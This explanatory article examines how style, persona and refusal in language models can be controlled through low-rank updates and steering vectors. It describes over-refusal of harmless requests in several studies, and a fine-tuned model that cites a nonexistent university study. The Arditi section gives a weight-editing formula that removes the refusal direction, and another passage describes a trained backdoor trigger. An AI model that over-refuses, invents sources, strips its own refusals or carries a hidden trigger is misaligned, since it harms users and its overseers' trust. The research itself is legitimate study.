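# The low-dimensional structure of assistant style, persona and refusal in language models

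## What it means for a behaviour to occupy few dimensions

A large language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. Developers turn it into a chat assistant by training it further to answer questions in a recognisable style, keep to a default character and decline some requests. Much research suggests that this added behaviour has a simple internal form, because researchers can switch parts of it on or off by shifting the network's internal numbers along one direction or by making a very small change to its weights. They call such behaviour low-dimensional.

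Telling a model to drop a stylistic habit often fails. When Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4.1 for essays and forbade em dashes, the model still used 3.86 of them per thousand words. Yet a short training run on a modest set of examples can remove a habit that persists despite instructions. Such a run carries little information, so it should hardly change a habit that depends equally on all of the model's billions of weights. The habit may instead depend on a small part of what the model computes, which training changes and a prompt does not. Whether this is right depends on what "a small part" means, and researchers have meant at least three things by it.

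### Base models and post-training

A base model is a language model that developers have trained only to predict text, and this training does not distinguish a question from any other text to be continued. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model continued with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law, and a description of the calendar year 2009. The whole continuation resembles text from the web, and only its first few words answer the prompt.

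Post-training means all the later training that shapes behaviour, and Lambert divides it into three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers and the question-and-reply format. Preference training uses judgements about which of two answers is better, and Lambert regards it as largely a matter of style. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards favours answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Post-training takes far less data than the original training. *LoRA Without Regret*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, contrasts a terabit of weights with a gigabit or even a megabit of post-training data. This mismatch gave engineers a reason to try small updates well before anyone had a theory of why they work.

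### Weights, activations and the residual stream

The weights are the numbers that training sets. They form large matrices and stay the same whatever the user types. The activations are the numbers that the model computes from a particular text. At each layer, every token (a word or a piece of one) has its own vector of activations, often several thousand numbers long. A prompt can change only the activations, which the model computes using the fixed weights. Training changes the weights, and therefore the activations on every later prompt, including prompts that never mention the habit.

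A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, keeps one running vector for each token, the residual stream. Write x for this vector as it enters a layer. The layer adds the output of its attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and then the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately:

x̃ = x + Attn(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

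x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability articles, describes each part of this design as taking its input from the stream through a linear projection and adding its result back. A vector added at one layer therefore remains in the sum for the layers above, unless one of them cancels it. A researcher who adds a vector by hand is performing the same operation as a layer. This is why researchers talk about directions. A direction is a vector r̂ of length 1 in the space of activations, and the dot product r̂·x measures how far an activation x extends along it.

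### Rank, singular values and LoRA

A weight matrix W turns an input vector x into an output Wx. Training changes the matrix to W + ΔW, where ΔW is the weight update. The rank of ΔW is the number of independent directions in its output. If every ΔWx lies on one line, the rank is 1, and if the outputs fill a plane, the rank is 2. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can have a rank as high as 4,096.

Singular values add sizes to this count. Any matrix equals a sum of rank-1 pieces,

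ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where the v's are perpendicular unit vectors on the input side, the u's are perpendicular unit vectors on the output side, and the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … give the factor by which the matrix stretches an input along each v. The rank is the number of singular values above zero. A tiny value counts as much as a huge one, which is why researchers also use soft measures of rank that take size into account.

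Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, forces the update to have low rank from the outset. It leaves W frozen and trains two thin matrices, B with r columns and A with r rows:

W′ = W + BA

The rank of BA cannot exceed r, and multiplying BA by a constant, as implementations usually do, does not change this. For one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a full update has 16,777,216 trainable numbers. At r = 1, B and A have 4,096 each, for a total of 8,192, or 1/2,048 of the full update. Each further unit of rank adds another 8,192. A model has many such matrices, so the total is small only relative to the size of the model. Thinking Machines counts 3 million trainable numbers for rank-1 LoRA on all the weight matrices of Llama-3.1-8B, which has about eight billion weights.

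### A rank-1 update by hand

At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row aᵀ, so ΔW = b aᵀ. Take three dimensions, with b = (2, 0, −1) and a = (1, 2, 0). The rows of ΔW are then (2, 4, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (−1, −2, 0). Every row is a multiple of a, every column is a multiple of b, and six numbers fix all nine entries. Applied to an input, the update gives

ΔWx = b(aᵀx) = (a·x) b

which is one number, a·x, times the vector b.

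| Input x | a·x | ΔWx |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 5) | 5 | (10, 0, −5) |
| (1, 0, 7) | 1 | (2, 0, −1) |
| (2, −1, 4) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| (−1, −1, 0) | −3 | (−6, 0, 3) |

The output is a multiple of b for every input x. The third coordinate of x does not affect the output, because the third coordinate of a is zero. The only nonzero singular value is the length of a times the length of b, which here is √5 × √5 = 5.

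So a sets the amount of the shift and b sets its direction. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) similarly interprets LoRA as conditional steering, in which the rows of A respond to patterns in the current activation and the columns of B supply the corresponding shifts. An adapter of rank r is a sum of r such pairs.

### When an update acts like a fixed vector

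Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations, or removing one, while the model generates text. The simplest kind adds the same vector s at every token, x′ = x + s. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes steering and weight training with one formula. A linear layer computes Wx + c, where c is a constant vector called the bias. Ordinary fine-tuning can change both W and c, standard LoRA changes only W, and adding a steering vector is equivalent to changing only c.

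| Change to a 4,096-wide layer | What it adds to the output | Dependence on the input | Trainable numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full update of W | ΔWx | any linear dependence | 16,777,216 |
| LoRA at rank 1 | (a·x) b | amount and sign only | 8,192 |
| Steering vector | s | none | 4,096 |

A fixed vector can therefore match a rank-1 update if and only if a·x is the same for every input that occurs. The inputs (3, 1, 5), (5, 0, 2) and (1, 2, −4) all give a·x = 5, so on these three the update above has the same effect as adding (10, 0, −5). For (2, −1, 4) and (4, 3, 1), a·x is 0 and 10, so the update adds nothing to the first and 10b to the second. The best single vector for this pair is the average, 5b, which is wrong by 5b on both inputs.

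Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, use the same kind of averaging to turn trained adapters into steering vectors. They compute how the activations begin to move as the adapter's strength rises from zero, average this over a set of inputs, and add the result as a constant. This introduces error if the activations respond nonlinearly to the adapter's strength or if the response differs between inputs. They prove that the mean squared error from variation between inputs is at most L²Q²/2, where L is the largest distance between two inputs in the set and Q limits how fast the response can change with the input. A constant vector therefore approximates an adapter better when the adapter has much the same effect on every input than when it works as a detector, responding only to some. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) likewise suggests, in its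 discussion of LoRA, that using one vector at every token may explain part of the gap between steering and full training.

Some trained adapters act almost like a fixed vector added to the model's activations. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with rank-64 adapters on tasks such as always picking the riskier of two options. They recorded what an adapter on a single layer added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Almost every pair of added vectors had a cosine similarity near 1 in absolute value (cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones), so the adapter mostly used one direction although it had room for 64. This shows that the vectors lay close to a single line, but not whether they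 had the same sign or size. Better evidence that a fixed vector can stand in for an adapter comes from a task about learning numerical functions, where extracting the direction and adding it everywhere reproduced much of the adapter's effect, though less reliably.

The match between weight updates and activation shifts is looser over a whole layer. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares small changes to an MLP's weights with small changes to its input. The resulting terms have the same form, except that changing the weights adds one term from the MLP's last matrix. A shift applied after the MLP can make up for the missing term. The steering studied in the paper is more flexible than adding a fixed vector, because the shift may depend on the activation, but steering and weight updates can still reach different functions. Suppose a layer outputs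 x + F(x), where F(x) is the MLP's contribution. Retraining the MLP's last matrix reweights F(x) but not x, while a linear shift applied after the sum changes x and F(x) together. Weighting x and F(x) separately therefore requires both retraining and steering.

### Finding a direction by subtraction

Steering needs a vector, and the difference-in-means method finds one without any training. A researcher collects two sets of texts that differ in the behaviour, runs the model on both, records the activations at one layer and one token position, and subtracts the averages:

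r = (mean activation with the behaviour) − (mean activation without it)

Suppose two texts with some habit give the activations (3, 1, 0) and (5, 1, 2), and two texts without it give (1, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 0). The means are (4, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 1), and subtracting the second from the first gives r = (3, −1, 0). In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this subtraction with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They computed a candidate vector at every layer for each formatting token after the user's instruction, then kept the one that controlled refusal best on separate validation prompts while changing other behaviour least.

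The vector r is an average of individual differences, which can point in quite different directions. Pairing the four texts above in order gives the differences (2, 0, −2) and (4, −2, 2), whose cosine similarity is only 0.29. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering works better the more closely the individual differences align with their average, which makes sense because steering adds the same vector to every text.

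With r in hand, there are two standard operations. Activation addition computes x′ = x + αr, where α sets the strength. Directional ablation removes whatever part of x lies along the direction:

x′ = x − r̂(r̂·x)

Unlike a fixed shift, ablation subtracts more from activations that extend further along r̂. The subtracted term is a rank-1 function of x, with a and b both equal to r̂. Arditi and colleagues show that ablation can be built into the weights by replacing each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − r̂r̂ᵀW. This equivalence between an activation edit and a low-rank weight edit is exact but narrow. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) warns that a linear edit placed before a linear map equals a low-rank weight change at that location, but that this does not make it equivalent to a trained LoRA adapter across a nonlinear transformer.

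### Three claims under one name

People who call a behaviour low-dimensional may be making any of three claims. The few-parameters claim, which studies of intrinsic dimension test, is that training could produce the behaviour by adjusting only a few numbers. The low-rank-update claim is that the weight change ΔW produced by a particular training run has low rank. The small-subspace claim is that, when the model runs, the activations that carry the behaviour vary along only a few directions. These claims are easy to confuse, but none of them implies the others.

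The number of trainable parameters in an update is different from its rank. If P is a fixed random 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of full rank and training adjusts only a single number z, with ΔW = zP, the update has one parameter but rank 4,096. A rank-1 update to a matrix of this size, meanwhile, has 8,192 numbers to set. The rank that is sufficient for a task can also be lower than the rank of the update that training produces. Thinking Machines found that rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, so an update of very low rank was enough there. But *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) reports that when training is free to change all the weights, its updates have full rank in the strict sense, with a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones.

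Having few trainable parameters does not guarantee that a behaviour occupies a small subspace. For example, one can subtract a base model's weights from those of the finished assistant, multiply the difference by a number s, and add the result back to the base model. Changing s from 0 to 1 then produces the entire assistant, even if the two models' activations differ in many directions. One adjustable number is enough because the fixed difference already contains all the changes that turn the base model into the assistant. A small count of trainable parameters therefore means little unless one knows what the researchers fixed beforehand and how they chose it.

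Even if a single activation direction r̂ controls refusal, the model must still compute when to move along it. If the shift is g(x) r̂, where g is a complicated function of the request x, learning g could take many parameters and a high-rank update, even though every shift lies along one line. Conversely, a rank-1 update early in the network moves activations along one direction at its own layer, but later nonlinear layers can turn that movement into quite different changes for different texts. Wang, Engels and colleagues found something similar when they trained one fixed vector to produce a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. They added the same vector to the last token every time, yet the model chose the risky option only after the trigger. Their preliminary evidence suggests that the vector changed what information attention brought to the last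 token from earlier tokens, so its effect depended on those tokens.

### Three tests of a direction

The claim that a behaviour occupies few dimensions can be tested in three increasingly strict ways. A direction is sufficient if adding it produces the behaviour, necessary if removing it stops the behaviour, and complete if it accounts for all the variation in when the behaviour occurs, how strongly, and in what form. Arditi and colleagues tested sufficiency and necessity for refusal, and the direction they found passed both tests in 13 chat models.

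Showing that a vector is sufficient to produce a behaviour is weak evidence about how the model produces it, because many different vectors can be sufficient. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, explain this with linear algebra. Adding a small vector v to the activations changes the model's output scores by roughly Jv, where J is the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some other vector v₀, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect, so the output can't reveal which of them the model uses when it isn't steered. This argument applies only to small steering strengths. Their experiments on traits such as formality and politeness are less convincing. In one case, two vectors pointing largely in opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.54) gave similar scores, probably because neither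 changed the score much. Wang, Engels and colleagues provide more convincing examples of different vectors producing the same behaviour. They trained steering vectors for the same task from different random seeds, and the vectors had low similarity to one another and to the vector obtained by simple subtraction.

Removing directions to test whether they are necessary for refusal can mislead, because a model that writes gibberish also stops refusing. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, therefore count a removal as successful only if the behaviour disappears and the text stays coherent. They also found directions that are sufficient for refusal but not necessary. They compared refusing and compliant answers to the same harmless questions and extracted up to five directions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Adding these directions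 induced refusal, with little further gain beyond three, but removing them did not stop it, presumably because the model could produce refusals in other ways.

The same authors propose a measure called steering dimensionality, the smallest number of directions at which control stops improving, both for adding a behaviour and for removing it. Refusal from safety training had a steering dimensionality of one, while refusal in general contexts, such as under an instruction to decline every request, exceeded five.

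A direction can control a behaviour without capturing all of its variation. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal. The directions differed, but steering with each gave much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributed the differences to the style of the refusal. One direction might therefore control how often a model refuses, while others affect how it words the refusal.

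Another way to count dimensions is to measure how activations vary, without testing whether changing them controls the behaviour. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) counts the principal components (perpendicular directions, ranked by how much of the variation each captures) needed to cover 80% of the variance in activations. Refusals of harmless requests needed substantially more components than refusals of harmful ones. But activations also vary with topic, wording and length, so a high count may reflect how varied the requests were and doesn't establish how many dimensions refusal itself needs.

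## Stylistic habits that resist instructions and yield to small training runs

Stylistic habits make a good first case because a program can count them. A researcher can give a model the same prompts before and after an instruction or a small training run and compare how often it uses an em dash, a stock phrase or a sentence of the form "not X, but Y". The counts measure how well each method changes the habits, but they do not by themselves show how many dimensions style has.

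### What instructions achieve

In Freeburg's main experiment, twelve chat models from five companies wrote 1,000-word essays on everyday topics, once freely and once with a request for flowing prose without "any markdown formatting, headers, bullet points, bold text, or lists". Markdown is a plain-text notation that chat programs display as headings, lists and bold type. With the request, eleven of the models used no markdown, and the twelfth, Claude Haiku 3.5, used very little. Em dashes persisted more in some models. GPT-4.1's rate fell only from 10.62 per thousand words to 9.10, while GPT-5.4's, which was already low, fell from 1.43 to 0.29. In a follow-up experiment that banned em dashes outright, GPT-4.1 still used 3.86 per thousand words.

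The request did not mention em dashes, though, so a model that kept using them was not disobeying it. In the follow-up, Freeburg gave four models a prompt that added "Do not use em dashes". The table shows em dashes per thousand words.

| Instruction | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0.75 | 8.46 | 8.66 | 11.51 |
| No markdown | 0.15 | 0.19 | 4.75 | 8.20 |
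| No markdown, no em dashes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.57 | 3.86 |

The ban on em dashes cut GPT-4.1's use of them by two-thirds. The remaining rate is close to the average of 3.23 that Freeburg counted in eight published human essays, which ranged from 0.33 to 17.12. In 5,000-word essays, GPT-4.1's rate under the ban was 6.97, half its unrestricted rate. Claude Opus 4.6 used em dashes about as often as DeepSeek V3 when writing freely, but dropped nearly all of them when the prompt asked for plain prose. So how often a model uses em dashes does not predict how well an instruction will work. Resistance seems to depend more on how the particular model was trained than on anything about dashes.

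Freeburg suggests that em dashes are a remnant of markdown. On this account, base models learn from markdown-heavy web text to mark the boundaries between ideas with dashes, and post-training then strengthens or weakens the tendency. The direct evidence is slight. Freeburg could compare base and chat versions in only one model family. There, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B produced four em dashes in 8,186 words and the chat version produced none, so post-training reduced the habit. Freeburg acknowledges that the account is hard to falsify, because post-training could explain either a high or a low rate.

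Instructions also greatly reduced another well-known habit. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) studied the rhetorical figure in which a speaker rejects a statement and replaces it with a grander one, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." Three sizes of Claude wrote 72 short Italian texts, half of them with a one-line instruction to write affirmatively and avoid such phrasing. With the instruction, the figure's rate per ten thousand words fell from 39.6 to 10.9 in speeches and from 56.9 to 17.2 in argumentative essays. It also fell from 32.3 to 16.8 in promotional texts, but that drop could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43). The two larger models stopped using the figure when instructed, and the smallest used it about half as often.

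Instructions often remove most of a habit and sometimes all of it, but the result varies between models, and the user has to repeat the instructions in every conversation.

### A habit that spread from one setting to all of them

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that training rewarded in only one setting. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often than before and "gremlin" 52% more often. The increase grew with GPT-5.4, and the company traced it to an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

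The system prompt explained only part of this. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with creature words. Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it.

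A shift that ignores the prompt would produce an equal proportional rise. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and a token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. Adding δ to the logit of "goblin" multiplies the odds of that word by e^δ, whatever they were before. The word would stay much rarer outside the Nerdy setting but grow at the same rate there. The figures are consistent with such a shift but do not establish it, because OpenAI published no measurements of activations or weights.

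The habit could also have spread through the training data. OpenAI describes a loop in which rewarded answers contain a verbal tic, the model produces the tic more often, and some of its answers then become examples for supervised fine-tuning. The company found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

In March 2026 OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins, and it filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy setting. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction not to mention them to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool. The account gives no figures for how well the instruction worked or for a model trained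 after the changes to the reward and data. It shows how a reward for one small part of a product can affect the rest, but it does not show that a small training run is enough to remove the habit.

### Training on the token where a habit begins

Training a habit out of a model requires examples that lack the habit but otherwise resemble what the model would have written. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, generate such examples automatically. They first had each model write 2,000 pieces of fiction and compared its word and phrase frequencies with those of human text. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, used the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often as human writers did. They then put the most overused words and phrases on a ban list of up to 8,000 patterns.

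The Antislop Sampler enforces the list while the model writes. When a banned pattern appears in full, the sampler goes back to the pattern's first token, multiplies that token's probability by 10^(−10s), and draws again. The number s, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the ban. The sampler redraws only from tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's, which keeps the text coherent.

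This allows a banned word when no alternative is likely enough. Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next most likely token, "Mural", 0.0005. With s = 0.2, the probability of "Tapestry" falls to 0.0099. "Mural" is about 5% as likely as that, which is below a threshold of 10%, so "Tapestry" remains the only candidate and the sampler accepts it.

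Every time the sampler goes back, it also creates a training example containing the text so far, the rejected token, and a set of acceptable alternatives. For instance, after "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token might be "Elara" and the alternatives "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

Paech and colleagues train on these examples with a method they call final-token preference optimisation (FTPO). Let y_r be the logit of the rejected token, y_c the logit of a chosen token, and Δ_c = y_c − y_r the chosen token's lead. The first part of the training loss pushes each lead up to a margin m:

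L_pref = Σ w_c · ln(1 + e^(m − Δ_c)) / Σ w_c

Both sums run over the chosen tokens. The weight w_c equals (m − Δ_c)/m, clamped to between 0 and 1, so a chosen token stops contributing once its lead reaches m.

If the margin is the default 2 and the logits are 5 for "Elara", 4 for "Nadia", 6 for "Freya" and 8 for "Isolde", then the three alternatives lead "Elara" by −1, 1 and 3, which gives them weights of 1, 0.5 and 0. "Isolde" is more than 2 ahead, so it doesn't affect the loss, which is (3.05 + 0.5 × 1.31)/1.5 ≈ 2.47. Training pushes "Nadia" and "Freya" up relative to "Elara", with most of the pressure on "Nadia".

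Two further terms limit side effects:

L = L_pref + λ₁L_target + λ₂L_other

L_target penalises the chosen and rejected logits for moving more than a set distance from their values in the original model. L_other penalises any movement in the logits of all other tokens. Both use squared differences between logits because a penalty on probabilities would also affect unrelated words. When the probability of "Elara" falls, other probabilities have to rise.

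The usual alternative is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Paech and colleagues trained with DPO on the same final-token examples, but DPO raises the probability of only one chosen token per example and has no cut-off for chosen tokens that are already more likely than the rejected one. The table compares the results for Gemma 3 12B. Language models graded writing quality and long stories, and vocabulary diversity is relative to the original model.

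| Training | Banned patterns removed | Writing quality | Long stories | Vocabulary diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

Banning the first token of every pattern was much worse. If "catatonic" begins with the token "cat", this method also blocks every other word that begins with that token, and with 8,000 patterns the quality score fell to 28. The sampler alone removed every banned pattern without lowering quality, but it slowed generation by 69% to 96%, which is the main reason for training the change into the weights.

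The comparison somewhat disadvantages DPO, because training with both methods continued until the model preferred a chosen token in 85% of examples, while in a separate test DPO's output quality began to fall sharply at about 40%. A shorter DPO run would probably have done less damage and removed fewer patterns. FTPO also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 59.0% to 55.9% with 2,000 patterns, although accuracy did not fall with 8,000. Llama 3.3 70B became repetitive under this kind of training, so the team trained only its output matrix, which turns the last activations into logits. This removed just 66% of the banned patterns.

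The method makes a high-rank update to part of the network. For Gemma, Paech and colleagues trained only the last five layers and the output matrix, using LoRA adapters of rank 256. They found that a high rank let them reach their training target with less damage to the model. That is unsurprising if thousands of names and phrases each need a separate adjustment. A remedy can therefore be automatic and take little compute without being low-dimensional.

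### Training on a few hundred plain answers

A simpler approach is supervised fine-tuning on answers written in the desired style. Marquardt and Brule (2025) compared this with prompting in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*. They wanted short, conversational answers for a voice assistant, and counted an answer as conversational if it scored at least 60 on the Flesch reading-ease formula, which gives higher scores to text with short words and sentences. With a detailed system prompt that named the formula and the target score, Llama 3.2 1B produced such answers 23% of the time, GPT-4o mini 29% and GPT-4.1 mini 46%. After training on 9,000 examples, all three models exceeded 97% with a shorter prompt.

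With only 100 examples, the two GPT models passed 90%. Llama's results depended heavily on the training settings. Marquardt and Brule tried eighteen combinations of adapter rank, learning rate and numerical precision, and with 100 examples only three passed 90%. All three used the highest learning rate and stored the frozen weights in 8-bit precision. The worst combination reached 23%, almost the same as without training. A hundred examples can thus be enough to change a model's tone, but only if the training is aggressive enough.

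The test also favours training over prompting. The researchers trained the model only on answers that scored 75 or more on the same formula. A model can imitate such answers much more easily than it can calculate a readability score while writing. The study's sponsor, Restack, sells software for running fine-tuned models.

Kannike (2026), in *Qwen3-4B with the AI writing tics trained out*, went further and tried to remove a whole set of habits from a small open model. Kannike, a developer working on a laptop, wrote a detector that looks for em dashes, "not X, but Y", lists of three, words such as "delve" and several other features, then adds up a weighted count per thousand words. The original model averaged 121, and by Kannike's reckoning human writing usually scores below 15. Because Kannike had already tried two other interventions on the same model, their effects can be compared:

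| Intervention | Effect | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Steering away from the assistant's tone, plus a plain-style prompt | score of about 15 | needs the prompt and extra code every time the model runs |
| Reversing the sign of four neurons | 70% fewer "not X, but Y" sentences | affects only this habit |
| Adapter trained on 161 answers, plus the four-neuron edit | score of 12.5 | flat, diary-like prose |

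The trained model wrote no em dashes on 40 new prompts, while the original used 20.5 per thousand words, and it still answered all 30 factual quiz questions correctly. On human-written text, its predictions differed from the original model's by only about a third as much as they did under steering. Kannike trained the adapter with the neuron edit switched on and released the two together, so the score of 12.5 is for both combined.

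The 161 answers took more work to produce than one might expect for so few. Kannike used distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate answers written by a teacher model. Each teacher combined the most successful methods so far, and the student learned to give similar answers without the teacher's prompt. The first round brought the score down to about 20. The second teacher was the model from the first round with the neuron edit and a plain-style prompt, and a student trained on its 171 best answers scored 9.9.

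That student had the best score but wrote badly. Its opinion pieces took no position, and one article cited a university study that did not exist. It did what the prompt asked 60% of the time, compared with 78% for the original model. It also joined sentences with ", which" or ", so" 28 times as often as the original, a habit that Kannike's detector did not check for. The teacher's prompt had recommended joining sentences this way, and two rounds of imitation amplified the habit.

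For the final round, Kannike told the teacher model to put the task first and had it write three answers to each of 288 prompts. About 30% of the answers, covering 161 prompts, passed a stricter set of checks. The student model trained on them scored slightly worse, at 12.5, but did what the prompt asked 80% of the time. Its use of ", which" to join clauses fell from 1.4 to 0.3 times per hundred words. If the earlier figure of 28 times refers to the same construction, 0.3 is still about six times the original rate.

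These results come from one developer's blog, and nobody has tested the model on readers who did not know which version they were reading. The score is Kannike's own and helped select the training answers, so a low score partly shows that the student learned to satisfy the detector. The score also varies between runs. The same final model scored 10.2 when the adapter was kept separate from the weights. The new joining habit still shows that some habits can increase as others decline, because a student learns everything its examples have in common, including features nobody chose or measured.

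### Adjusting the strength of an adapter

Boggia also trained a rank-32 adapter on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, to reduce the "not X, but Y" family of corrections in Italian. Boggia paired emphatic sentences with plain versions of the same content and trained the adapter on the plain versions from 797 pairs. The rate of these corrections fell from 75.4 to 1.7 per ten thousand words, a reduction of 98%. The one-line instruction had reduced the rate by 48% to 72%, but on Claude models, so the two results are not a fair comparison of prompting and training.

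An earlier attempt with DPO failed. After training on 570 pairs, the model could distinguish the plain answers from the emphatic ones in its training data, but its rate of using the figure in new texts rose from 60.3 to 68.9. Boggia concludes that supervised training works where preference training alone does not. However, the supervised run also had more data, and DPO removed about 80% of banned patterns in experiments by Paech and colleagues, although quality fell. Their examples isolated the exact token where a habit began, while Boggia's pairs differed over whole passages, which may have given the model other ways to distinguish them.

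The adapter can also be applied at partial strength. If its update is BA, the model can use W + αBA, where α = 0 switches it off and α = 1 applies it fully. Boggia measured the figure per ten thousand words at five settings:

| α | Speeches | Promotional texts | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.5 | 68.5 | 51.3 |
| 0.25 | 33.3 | 96.0 | 38.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 32.7 | 37.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.0 | 7.7 | 12.3 |
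| 1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 0.0 |

A single number, α, can therefore reduce the habit from its normal rate to almost nothing. It can also be set to aim for a human rate, which Boggia considers a better goal than zero because some corrections are useful. The right setting depends on the genre. Arguments come close to Boggia's human reference of about 12 at α = 0.75, but speeches reach theirs, about 14, between 0.25 and 0.5. In promotional texts the rate rises before it falls, so the adapter does more than reduce one quantity evenly.

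Each figure in the table comes from only two prompts with six texts each, so some of the irregularity may be noise. The true human rate may also be much lower than the reference rates of 12 or 14. When annotators checked a first version of the Italian detector, 82% of the passages it flagged in model-written text were real cases, compared with only 17% in human text. Boggia did not measure whether the adapter preserved the meaning of the texts.

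### Hedging and lists

Evidence on hedging phrases such as "possibly" or "it seems" is limited and mostly concerns adding them. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) introduces a fine-tuning method that matches hedges to a model's confidence. The researchers sample several answers to each question, measure how far they agree, add suitable hedges and train the model on the result. The method requires only a set of prompts and the model itself, which suggests that teaching a model when to hedge takes fairly few resources. It does not show that a small training run could remove needless hedges and keep the useful ones.

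Training can also increase hedging by accident. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports this for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, after DPO on pairs of answers rated by another language model. The share of answers with at least one hedge rose from 79% to 98% on one benchmark and from 11% to 55% on another. The researchers suggest that the model learned the rating model's stylistic preferences.

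Prompts can change hedging too, but they can also make answers worse. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) tested a Llama and a Qwen chat model with an instruction to use words such as "may" and "might" in place of definite claims. The instruction set no limit on length or depth, yet the measured quality of the answers fell by about 26% in both models. Removing hedges is likely to be harder than removing em dashes, because a model that never hedged would have to present uncertain claims as certain.

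Unlike habits that resist instructions, bulleted lists are easy to remove with a prompt. In Freeburg's experiment, one sentence in the prompt removed them from nearly every model's output, so there is less need for training. A developer might still want a model that avoids lists without being told, but there is little evidence on small training runs with that specific aim.

### What remains when the em dash has gone

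Some newer models rarely use em dashes. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study by the marketing agency Graphite, compared 10,000 human articles with 90,000 articles by nine models on the same topics. GPT-6 Astra used em dashes 88% less often than the human writers. In an update to the study, Claude Opus 5.5 used 0.015 em dashes per thousand words, down from 2.92 for Opus 5, as Franzen (2026) reported for the news site VentureBeat in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*.

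Thousands of other markers remain. Graphite counts a word, phrase or sentence pattern as a "tell" if a model uses it at least twice as often as the human writers do and it is common enough to measure. Druck found nearly 13,000 tells across the nine models. Astra had about 3,700, slightly more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Em dashes all but disappeared between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, but the total number of tells fell by only 4%, from 2,666 to 2,548.

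Many tells also change from one version to the next. Sol and Astra share only 45% of the tells found in either model. Sol wrote "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, and Astra wrote "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. Druck told Franzen that developers probably target the best-known tells, but the analysis cannot show which training decisions caused the changes. The totals depend on the thresholds Graphite set and come from web articles written in response to one fixed prompt.

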